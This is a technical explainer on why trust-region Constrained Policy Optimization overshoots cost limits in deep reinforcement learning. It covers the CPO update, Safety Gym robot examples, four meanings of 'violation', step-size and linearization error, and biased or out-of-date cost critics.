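# Why trust-region constrained policy optimization still violates cost limits with deep networks

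## Cost limits, the CPO update and what counts as a violation

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, on average, under a fixed limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented it as the first general-purpose method that works with neural networks and keeps every policy near the limit throughout training. They also proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit. But agents trained with CPO often exceed their limits, sometimes by a wide margin, on tasks where simpler methods without such a bound mostly comply.

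Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of picking each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

A small robot must drive to a series of goals during an episode of 1,000 steps, and it earns reward for progress towards the current goal. Some circular patches of floor are hazards. The robot can drive across them, and the shortest route may well do so, but each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost. The designer allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. This example comes almost unchanged from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. *Benchmarking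 Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced the suite. The simulator redraws the layout for every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe path.

The designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which weight produces a desired level of safety. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot's costs were very high, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

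A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two signals apart. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function $R$. The constrained kind adds a cost function $C$ and a cost limit $d$. A policy $\pi$ then has two scores, its return and its cost return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t \qquad\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_t$$

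The task is to find the policy with the largest $J(\pi)$ among those with $J_C(\pi)\le d$. Both scores are expectations, averaged over the randomness in an episode. CPO's theory uses a discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1, which makes later steps count for less, whereas the limit of 25 in the robot example counts all 1,000 steps equally. A robot that incurs a cost of 25 spread evenly over its episode has a discounted cost return of only about 5 at $\gamma=0.995$, the value in Achiam and colleagues' experiments.

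### The update as the theory states it

CPO improves a policy in many small steps. In each iteration it runs the current policy $\pi_k$ to collect a batch of experience, then computes a new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ from that batch. A candidate policy's cost return is unknown until the candidate has run, so CPO estimates it from the experience of $\pi_k$. This estimate is called a surrogate.

The surrogate rests on the cost advantage, written $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$: how much more cost follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from letting the current policy choose. Suppose the robot is close to a hazard and can expect to pay 6 from here on if it drives as usual. If a sharp left turn brings the expected cost down to 2, that turn has a cost advantage of −4. The reward advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for reward. Write $\bar A(\pi)$ and $\bar A_C(\pi)$ for the average reward advantage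 and the average cost advantage of the actions that a candidate policy $\pi$ would choose in the states that $\pi_k$ visited. The ideal CPO update is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \bar A(\pi)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The update chooses the policy whose actions are predicted to be best for reward, provided that the old cost return plus the predicted change in cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence averaged over the states in the old policy's experience, $\bar D_{KL}$. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The policies within radius $\delta$ of the old one form the trust region. If the robot's cost return is 20 per episode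 and the limit $d$ is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by up to 5 in exchange for reward. If the cost return is 30, the excess $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is 5, and the predicted cost has to fall by at least that much.

Both averages take their states from the old policy and only their actions from the new one. A policy that cuts corners more tightly will also visit states that the old policy seldom reached, and the surrogate ignores this shift. For very small policy changes the error is negligible, because the surrogate and the true cost return agree to first order. The trust region is meant to keep changes small enough for this agreement to hold.

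CPO takes its trust region from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* for learning without constraints. Their theory penalizes the difference between the old and new policies, but the penalty is so large that steps would be tiny. TRPO instead uses a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over states because a limit at every state is impractical to enforce. Achiam and colleagues did the same for learning with cost constraints. With the full penalty, every update would provably stay within the cost limit, but the steps would be small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The trust-region version takes larger steps but only bounds how far a policy can exceed the limit.

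### What changes when the policy is a neural network

Even this update is too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters, so the working algorithm solves a simpler problem. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters. The simpler problem is

$$\max_{x}\ g^{T}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{T}x\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,x^{T}Hx\le\delta$$

CPO approximates both surrogates as linear functions of the parameter step. The reward becomes its gradient $g$ times the step, and the cost becomes the current excess $c$ over the limit plus the cost gradient $b$ times the step. CPO approximates the KL divergence as a quadratic, since the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy and the first nonzero term is quadratic. The matrix $H$ in that term describes how quickly the policy's behavior shifts as the parameters move in each direction.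 With a single cost constraint, the approximate problem has a closed-form solution.

The solution requires $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the policy networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. There are 65,536 weights between those layers, and the block of $H$ for these weights alone has more than four billion entries. CPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that approximates the two products without forming $H$. The method only needs to multiply $H$ by vectors, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains for TRPO.

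CPO also has to estimate $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$, using batch averages in place of expectations. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so the estimate of how far the robot is over its limit comes from only 30 episode costs.

The last piece is the line search. Because the straight lines and the quadratic are only approximations, CPO checks the proposed step against the curved surrogate cost and the actual KL divergence, and shrinks the step until both conditions hold. This catches errors in the simplified problem but not errors in the data, because the check reuses the recorded batch, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes for the same procedure in TRPO. CPO therefore accepts the new policy before it has driven at all. If the excess cost is so large that no step inside the trust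 region appears to remove it, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and only lowers cost.

### Estimating the cost advantage

The recorded batch contains costs but no advantages. To get them, CPO trains a second network, the cost critic, which predicts the discounted future cost from any given state. Write its prediction as $V_C(s)$. A comparison of successive predictions then gives a rough verdict on each action:

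$$u_t = C_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t)$$

If the critic predicted a future cost of 3 from the robot's position, and the robot then incurred a cost of 1 and reached a position where the critic predicted 5, the residual $u_t$ is about +3, and the action looks bad. The weakness of this calculation is that two of its three terms are the critic's estimates.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the residuals that follow an action, with weights that shrink over time:

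$$\hat A_{C,t}=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,u_{t+l}$$

Schulman and colleagues developed generalized advantage estimation for rewards, and Achiam and colleagues applied it to costs as well. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$ it uses only the first residual, so it varies little from one batch to the next but is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted cost that the robot actually incurred from that point on, minus one prediction that does not bias the gradient. Critic errors then cause no systematic error, but the estimate is noisy because it includes later costs that have nothing to do with the action. Values in between trade bias against noise.

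Achiam and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 for reward in all experiments, but to 0.5 for cost with their more complex robots. At $\gamma=0.995$, a residual five steps after the action keeps about 75% of its weight under the reward setting and about 3% under the cost setting. If a bad turn leads the robot into a hazard several steps later, the cost estimate for that turn therefore reflects the hazard almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

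### The Lagrangian alternative

Lagrangian methods pursue the same goal more simply. They subtract the cost, weighted by a multiplier $\nu$, from the reward, and adjust $\nu$ during training by a rule such as $\nu\leftarrow\max(0,\ \nu+\alpha(J_C-d))$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and $\alpha=0.01$, the multiplier rises by 0.15, and it keeps rising with each update until the cost falls to the limit. Ray and colleagues combined this approach with TRPO, which gives TRPO-Lagrangian, and with a related algorithm, PPO. CPO also has a multiplier, inside the solution of its simplified problem, but calculates it from scratch at every update. Achiam and colleagues counted this as an advantage because a Lagrangian method is guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has converged, and its policies may break the limit before then.

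### Four meanings of "violation"

Whether CPO "violates the limit" depends on which cost one compares with 25.

A single update can push the robot over the cost limit $d$, for example by raising its cost per episode from 24 to 31. CPO's theory bounds the new policy's cost return, but the bound is somewhat above $d$ and holds only if the update is solved exactly with true advantages.

The policy at the end of training can exceed the cost limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent whose final policy does so below every agent whose final policy meets the limit, regardless of reward. CPO has no separate safeguard for the final policy, which comes from an update like any other. But CPO aims every update at the limit, so a run that settles above it, at a cost of 40, is more than an occasional overshoot. Many updates must have reduced cost by less than they were supposed to. Ray and colleagues found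 CPO above the limit on nearly all of their tasks.

Ray and colleagues also measure the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025, which allows 250,000 steps inside hazards over a training run of 10 million. A robot that incurs a cost of 100 per episode for the first million steps uses up 100,000 of these, and must then average under 17 per episode to stay within the allowance. It can easily end with a compliant policy and a cost rate well over 0.025. Ray and colleagues favor this measure because it counts every unsafe step, including those early in training, though they concede that a wildly oscillating run can score the same as a steady one and that a very long run can dilute a bad beginning. CPO limits the cost rate only indirectly, in that the average over training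 complies if the starting policy and all its successors do.

Finally, a single episode can exceed the limit even when the expected cost does not. If three out of four episodes have zero cost and the fourth has a cost of 100, the average is 25 and the policy complies by the definition above. CPO does not prevent this, because both its constraint and its bound concern expectations. Ray and colleagues mention several constraints that do address it: a cap on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk), or a separate limit for every state.

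None of these measures reflects how the unsafe steps are arranged in time. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths of similar total cost, one of which stays in the forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They argue that the longer stay is more dangerous and that the agent learns little from it about where the boundary lies. Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode as a fraction of the episode's length, keeps the largest value in each batch and averages over batches. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that spends 20 steps crossing one hazard scores 0.02, while one that crosses the edges of ten hazards for two steps each scores 0.002. In their experiments, they report each third of training separately and average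 only the worst tenth of the batches.

Their results on a Safety-Gymnasium task close to the running example (Safety-Gymnasium is a successor to Safety Gym), with a limit of 25, show how far the meanings can come apart:

| Measure | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| EMCC, last third of training | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Cost rate (0.025 matches the limit) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
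| Cost per episode, final policy | 42.6 | 27.07 |
| Cost per episode, worst half of episodes | 85.2 | 49.0 |

CPO met the limit when measured by cost rate, while TRPO-Lagrangian did not. The final policies of both methods exceeded the limit, CPO's by much more. The worst half of CPO's test episodes had twice the overall average cost, so a typical episode either had almost no cost or went far over the limit. These results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because they come from three training runs and ten test episodes per policy, and neither method learned to reach the goals (both ended with slightly negative reward).

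EMCC can also be low for a policy that exceeds the cost limit. On three versions of a simple navigation task with a cost limit of 5, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training. It had stopped exploring and was taking the shortest path through the forbidden zone, at a cost of 9 or more per episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost return.

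## Step size: what the guarantee allows and where the linear approximation fails

CPO's bound on how far one update can overshoot is Proposition 2 in Achiam and colleagues' paper. If the new policy solves the ideal update exactly, its cost return satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The average cost advantage of the new policy's actions varies by state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of that average over all states. It is zero when the new policy equals the old one, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and it tends to grow as the two policies move apart.

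Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$ in all their experiments. With these values, $\sqrt{2\delta}$ is about 0.141 and $(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.000025, so the bound permits an excess of about 5,629 times $\epsilon_C$. The permitted excess is below 1 only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.00018.

Real updates will rarely achieve that. In the earlier example, a sharp left turn beside a hazard had a cost advantage of −4. Suppose the old policy seldom makes this turn, and the new policy makes it one percentage point more often. The new policy's average advantage in that state is about −0.04, so $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.04 and the bound permits an excess of at least 225. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted cost return of only 200. The change made the robot safer in that state, but $\epsilon_C$ depends only on the magnitude of the average advantage,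 not its sign. It is also a maximum over every state, including states that the robot almost never reaches.

The surrogate uses the states that the old policy visited, so the proof needs a limit on how much those visits can change, and much of the looseness comes from this limit. Achiam and colleagues show that the total difference between the old and new state distributions is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the policies (the total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions). At their settings, the average distance can be as large as 0.071, which allows a total difference of about 28. The total difference between two probability distributions can never exceed 2, so at these settings the limit doesn't restrict which states the new policy visits. Replacing 28 with 2 would tighten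 the bound to 400 times $\epsilon_C$, but $\delta$ would then have to fall about 200-fold, to 0.00005, before the size of the trust region affected the bound.

Actual overshoots can be much smaller than the loose bound allows. In Achiam and colleagues' simpler tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit with the same $\delta$ and $\gamma$. But the bound cannot explain that result and gives no reason to expect it elsewhere. The bound also covers only the exact update, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the theory does not analyze how far CPO's approximate problem departs from the exact one.

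### Why CPO gave up the stricter update

The version with the full penalty on policy change, which guarantees compliance, adds an allowance for error to the predicted cost. With $\bar A_C(\pi)$ again the average cost advantage of the candidate policy's actions, the condition is

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\le d$$

With a large enough coefficient $\beta_k$, the left side is an upper bound on the new policy's true cost return, so every policy that passes this test meets the limit. If the current policy meets the limit, at least one policy always passes, because leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty.

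The guarantee allows only very small steps because $\beta_k$ is so large. The bound gives $\beta_k=\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 56,286 times $\epsilon_C$ at $\gamma=0.995$. If a robot's cost return is 5 below the limit, the update leaves the predicted cost unchanged, and $\epsilon_C$ is fixed at 0.1, the KL divergence can be at most 0.0000008. This is more than 12,000 times smaller than CPO's usual radius. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the step, the step is more than 100 times shorter. A training run that needs 10 million environment steps with ordinary updates would need over a billion to cover the same distance.

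CPO therefore drops this allowance and relies on the trust region. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which presents a later method for stricter kinds of constraint, reports that the method's theoretical coefficients lead to very small steps too, so it also uses a trust region in their place.

### Two errors that grow with the step

*Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two common ways to approximate how a policy's return will change. One keeps the old policy's distribution of states and changes only the actions. The other is linear in the network's parameters. CPO applies the second on top of the first, and each has its own error.

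A small example shows the error from using the old states. At a junction, the robot takes a short route with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes a long, safe one. On the short route, it drives through a large hazard with probability 0.4, at a cost of 100, and otherwise drives around it. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16. Suppose an update raises both probabilities to 0.5. The surrogate estimates the effect of each change separately and adds them. Taking the short route more often adds 4, given how the old policy drove there. Driving through the hazard more often also adds 4, given how often the old policy took that route. The prediction is 24, but the true cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. The surrogate misses the extra cost of the robot both reaching the hazard more often and driving through it more often when it gets there. If both probabilities rise to 0.6 instead, the prediction is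 32 and the true cost is 36, so doubling the change quadruples the error.

The second error arises because a network turns parameters into probabilities through a nonlinear function. Suppose the probability of driving through the hazard is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ for some parameter $\theta$, and it is currently 0.1. A linear approximation predicts that raising $\theta$ by 1 will raise the probability to 0.19, but it actually rises to 0.23. This error exists even if the robot visits the same states as before. CPO's line search tests the surrogate without linearizing it, so it can detect this error but not the error from changed states.

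Both errors are negligible for very small steps. If the cost return is a smooth function of the parameters, each error grows roughly with the square of the step size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) estimates cost gradients differently but also controls its error through the squared length of the parameter update.

### A worked example

Let the cost return be 20 and the limit 25. Moving the parameters by $x$ in some direction raises the cost with a slope of 10, and the cost curves upwards with a curvature of 40. The curvature here combines both errors. CPO's linear model and the true cost are then

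$$\text{predicted}=20+10x,\qquad \text{actual}=20+10x+\tfrac12\cdot 40\,x^2$$

The linear model allows a step of 0.5, at which it predicts that the cost will equal the limit. The actual cost is 30, which is over the limit. A step of 0.25 has a predicted cost of 22.5 and an actual cost of 23.75, which is within the limit.

The trust region requires $\tfrac12 Hx^2\le\delta$, so halving the maximum step $x$ means cutting $\delta$ to a quarter. If $H$ is 0.08 along this direction, $\delta = 0.01$ allows a step of up to 0.5, and $\delta = 0.0025$ allows a step of up to 0.25.

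| Step | Radius $\delta$ it uses up | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 22.5 | 23.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.000625 | 21.25 | 21.56 | 0.31 |

The error is proportional to $\delta$, while the distance each update covers is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Reducing the radius $\delta$ to a quarter of its value therefore cuts the error by three quarters, but covering the same distance takes twice as many updates.

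### What happens at the limit

The error does no harm while the robot is well below its limit. With a cost return of 10, the same step of 0.5 has a predicted cost of 15 and an actual cost of 20, which is still within the limit. But a robot can often earn more reward by accepting more cost, as when the shortest route leads through a hazard, so training raises the cost until it reaches the limit. Once the constraint binds, the step that is optimal under CPO's approximation has a predicted cost of exactly 25, so the robot exceeds the limit if the actual cost is any higher than predicted.

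CPO does not shorten its steps near the limit to make up for this. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out that TRPO's approximate objective is linear, so it always reaches its maximum at the edge of the allowed region. TRPO therefore attempts the largest step it can take, whereas the theory recommends the smallest. CPO has the same linear objective. At the limit, it can still take a full-length step in a direction that raises reward and has no predicted effect on cost. The exception is when the reward and cost gradients point in exactly the same direction, which noisy estimates will hardly ever do.

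Suppose the cost's curvature is 40 in every direction and the robot's cost return is exactly at the limit of 25. CPO takes a step of length 0.5 that it predicts will keep the cost at 25, but the curvature adds 5 and the cost rises to 30. At the next update, CPO uses part of the step to remove the excess of 5 and the rest to gain reward. This step also has length 0.5, so the curvature adds 5 again and the cost ends up back at 30. The excess stays at 5 as long as the cost slope is steep enough for the correction to fit within the trust region.

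This could explain a run that settles somewhat above its limit, but only if the cost curves upwards along CPO's steps, which the mathematics does not guarantee. In the junction example, the cost curves downwards if the robot takes the short route more often (0.5) but drives through the hazard less often (0.3). The surrogate then predicts a cost of 16 while the true cost is 15, so CPO would settle slightly below its limit. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the observed excess comes from step size.

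Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it by a lot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit. The second cause matters here because an update that starts just below the limit can take a full-length step straight toward it. Their method reshapes the trust region so that it shrinks in the direction of the limit.

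### How well the approximations predict real changes

The best measurements of the surrogate come from learning without constraints. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with TRPO and PPO. At several stages of training, they moved the parameters by different amounts along the algorithm's update and compared the surrogate with the true reward, which they measured using a million recorded steps for each parameter setting.

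Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose and fell together. Later, with the usual batch of about 2,000 steps, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. When Ilyas and colleagues computed updates from several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's update still led to lower reward.

The TRPO result is evidence against step size as the main cause, since CPO inherits its update from TRPO. With enough data, the same surrogate worked well even at the trust-region radii of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 that Ilyas and colleagues chose by grid search, which are 4 to 13 times CPO's usual 0.01. If the old states or the curvature had been the main problem, more data would not have helped. CPO's batches of 30,000 or more environment steps fall between the two amounts of data in this comparison.

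There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to CPO. Ilyas and colleagues measured reward, and a hazard's cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 at its edge, may be harder to extrapolate. CPO also needs a more accurate surrogate than TRPO, which only needs one that gives a direction that improves reward. If TRPO's surrogate predicts a reward gain of 10 and the robot gains 5, training still makes progress, but if CPO's surrogate predicts a cost increase of 5 and the cost rises by 10, the robot can break the limit.

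Wang and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that in many robot control tasks the return is not a smooth function of the parameters, because tiny differences in movement grow over time, as in chaotic systems. They estimate that a parameter change of length $\|x\|$ changes the return by an amount on the order of $\|x\|^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha=-\log\gamma/\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is the rate at which small differences grow. At $\gamma=0.995$, the exponent falls below 1 once differences grow by more than about half a percent per time step. The gradient may then not exist, and shorter optimization steps help less than the worked example suggests. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving the optimization step would reduce the change in return by only 29%.

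The evidence for this is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that the true reward of a simulated humanoid looked jagged when they estimated it from few samples and relatively smooth when they used many. This suggests much of the roughness an algorithm encounters is noise in its own estimates. Their plots cannot rule out finer roughness at distances much shorter than one update, which would matter because CPO extrapolates from gradients taken at the current policy.

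The KL approximation is more accurate than the surrogate. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) measured the average KL divergence between successive TRPO policies on the humanoid task, with a trust-region radius of 0.07. TRPO kept within its trust region, and the result was much the same on states and actions that the update had not used. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a trust-region method for hard safety constraints, directly compares predicted and actual changes. It reports that the method's quadratic model overestimates the KL divergence. This error makes the steps shorter than they need to be, which is safer than making them too long.

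But an accurate average can hide large changes in the few states that matter. Achiam and colleagues' policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean is set by the network. If the spread stays fixed, a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to moving the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. A robot that complies with a cost limit of 25 spends at most 2.5% of its episode inside hazards. If an update changes the policy only in those states, the KL divergence there can reach 0.4, which moves the mean by 0.89 standard deviations, while the average over all states stays at 0.01. No published measurement cited here separates hazard states from the others. However, *Implementation Matters* also found that the probabilities of individual actions changed by more than PPO's ratio limit, in TRPO as well as in PPO, which hints that averages hide a good deal.

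### Experiments that vary the radius

Training CPO on the same task with several values of $\delta$, changing nothing else, would help test whether the errors described in this section cause most of its excess cost. If they do, a smaller $\delta$ should reduce the excess roughly in proportion. If the excess comes from a biased cost critic, a smaller $\delta$ would make much less difference.

The closest thing to a test of step size is a small table in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (2022), which uses CPO as a baseline on a Safety Gym task where a simple robot presses buttons. After 300 epochs, the costs, averaged over five runs, were 75.2, 68.6 and 83.2 at "step sizes" of 0.0001, 0.00003 and 0.00001. A second set of runs varied a "clip ratio" from 0.05 to 0.2 and ended with costs between 61.3 and 76.1. Ray and colleagues' limit for such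 tasks is 25, so every setting far exceeded it, and the smallest step size had the highest cost.

If "step size" means $\delta$, this is strong evidence against step size as the explanation, because the radii were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than 0.01 and CPO still went far over the limit. There are good reasons to doubt that reading, though. CPO has no clip ratio, which is a PPO setting, so it is unclear what the experiment varied. Also, with a radius of 0.00001, each update can move the mean action by about 0.0045 standard deviations. Even if every update pushes the same way, that adds up to only 1.3 standard deviations over 300 updates, assuming one update per epoch. That seems too little to learn the task, yet the robot at this setting earned an average return of 17.2, about as much as at the other settings. The "step size" may well have been a learning rate for one of the networks, in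 which case the table is not evidence about the trust region.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compares CPO with and without its line search at $\delta=0.01$ and conjectures that the line search would matter little at a smaller radius. The worked example would suggest the same, since a shorter step leaves less error for the line search to catch, but the comparison does not include a smaller radius.

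Reducing the radius $\delta$ to prevent small overshoots also slows recovery from large ones, and an untrained robot often starts far over the limit. Suppose the cost return is 60, the limit is 25 and the slope stays at 10. Steps of 0.5 reduce the cost return by at most 5 each, so the robot needs about seven updates to comply. A quarter of the radius halves the step length, so it needs about 14. At 30,000 environment steps per update, the robot spends an extra 210,000 steps above the limit, all of which count towards the cost rate.

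## Cost critics that are biased or out of date

Shorter steps help less when the cost advantages are wrong. CPO calculates them with the cost critic, whose errors affect the constraint $c+b^{T}x\le 0$ mainly through the cost slope $b$.

CPO can measure the excess $c$ from the recorded episode costs, without the critic. But the slope needs an advantage estimate for every recorded action:

$$b=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_k}\left[\hat A_C(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

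The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The average of these directions, weighted by the advantages, is a direction that makes the policy more costly, and CPO limits movement in that direction. With a poor critic, CPO can have an accurate estimate of how far the policy exceeds the cost limit and still make an update that does not remove the excess.

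Achiam and colleagues prove an identity that gives a cheap check on the critic. For any function $f$ of the state, however inaccurate,

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,f(s_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[C+\gamma f(s')-f(s)\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the state after $s$. If the critic predicts a future cost of 3 at the start and the true figure is 5, the residuals have to make up the difference. At $\gamma=0.99$ they average +0.02 per step. This check only gives the critic's error at the start of an episode, though, and the harm depends on how the error varies from state to state.

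### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the slope

Suppose the robot drives from a spot with an expected future cost of 1.95 towards a cluster of hazards, reaching a spot where the expected future cost is 5. The move itself incurs no cost. At $\gamma=0.99$, its cost advantage is $0.99\times5-1.95=+3$, so the move is risky.

If the critic's predictions are 4 too low in every state, the one-step estimate becomes $0.99\times1-(-2.05)=3.04$. The error almost cancels, and the remaining 0.04 has no effect on the slope on average because it is the same for every action.

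If the critic is right about the first spot but predicts 1 instead of 5 near the hazards, the estimate is $0.99\times1-1.95=-0.96$, so the risky move looks safer than the policy's average action. Once the robot is among the hazards, the same error lowers the estimated cost of staying there by 3.96 but doesn't lower the estimated cost of leaving for a correctly judged state, so the estimate understates the benefit of leaving.

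Generalized advantage estimation reduces this error, because later residuals partly cancel the first one. The reduction depends on $\lambda$ and on how many steps the robot spends in misjudged states. For the same move, with a true advantage of +3 and a critic that is 4 too low, the average estimates are:

| $\lambda$ | Critic wrong in the next state only | Critic wrong in the next five states |
|---|---|---|
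| 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | −0.80 |
| 0.95 | 2.80 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, which Achiam and colleagues used for costs with their more complex robots, a critic error that covers a whole dangerous area reverses the sign of the estimated cost advantage almost as badly as it does in a one-step estimate. At $\lambda=0.95$, the move still looks risky, but less risky than it is.

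A tilted estimate of the cost slope causes violations at the limit, where CPO can still take full-length steps with no predicted effect on cost. Suppose the true cost rises with a slope of 6 in the direction of one of these steps. A step of 0.5 then raises the robot's cost from the limit of 25 to 28. The next update removes the excess 3, but the same error adds 3 again, so the cost stays at 28.

This example resembles the curvature example in the previous section, but its excess shrinks more slowly as the radius $\delta$ is reduced. Cutting the radius to a quarter halves the step, which halves this excess to 1.5, whereas the same cut reduced the curvature error to a quarter. Achiam and colleagues' general theorem shows the same difference in the worst case. It holds for any critic, and its error term is the distance between the policies multiplied by the largest average residual in any state.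 As the new policy approaches the old one, both factors go to zero if the critic is perfect, but only the distance does if the critic is wrong. Training CPO at several radii could therefore help to separate the two causes, provided that the critic is equally wrong in each run.

### Why the critic falls behind

CPO's critic can be out of date even though CPO is an on-policy method, which means that it learns from data that the current policy has just collected. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode for a CPO variant that calculates the advantages for a new batch before refitting the critic to it. The critic used to calculate them has therefore learned from earlier policies. This order makes sense because a critic that fitted the new batch perfectly would have residuals of zero, and the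 advantages would vanish.

Lag alone should make the critic underestimate costs while they are rising and overestimate them while they are falling. Suppose the old policy passed a hazard at a safe distance and the critic learned to expect a future cost of 1 there. If the new policy clips the hazard's edge and incurs a cost of 3, the prediction is too low exactly where the policy has become more dangerous. If the robot instead started out reckless and is becoming careful, the old data make the critic overestimate costs near hazards.

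The start of training is an exception. An untrained robot that incurs a cost of 60 per 1,000-step episode has a discounted future cost of about 6 at $\gamma=0.99$, but a newly initialized critic typically predicts close to zero. Until the critic catches up, it underestimates future cost even if the robot's costs are falling.

Sparse costs add a second difficulty. A robot that just meets a limit of 25 incurs no cost on 97.5% of its steps. Suppose that a critic is 4 too low in 2.5% of the recorded states and exact in the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.4, the same as for a critic that is off by 0.63 everywhere. Training on squared error penalizes the two errors equally, although the uniform one would hardly affect the slope and the local one can reverse the sign of an advantage.

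Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give the sparsity of costs as one reason to learn the full distribution of future costs. Suppose one visit in twenty to a state leads to a cost of 100 and the rest lead to none, while another state always leads to a cost of 5. Both average 5, so a critic that predicts only averages predicts the same value for both.

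### What Achiam and colleagues found about λ

Achiam and colleagues found that using $\lambda=1$ for costs made CPO unsafe, although it removes the critic's bias entirely and looks best in the table above. With the more complex robots, it led to large overestimates of the length of the cost slope, which caused CPO to take unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, but report that 0.92 worked nearly as well. For the simplest robot, the choice made no difference.

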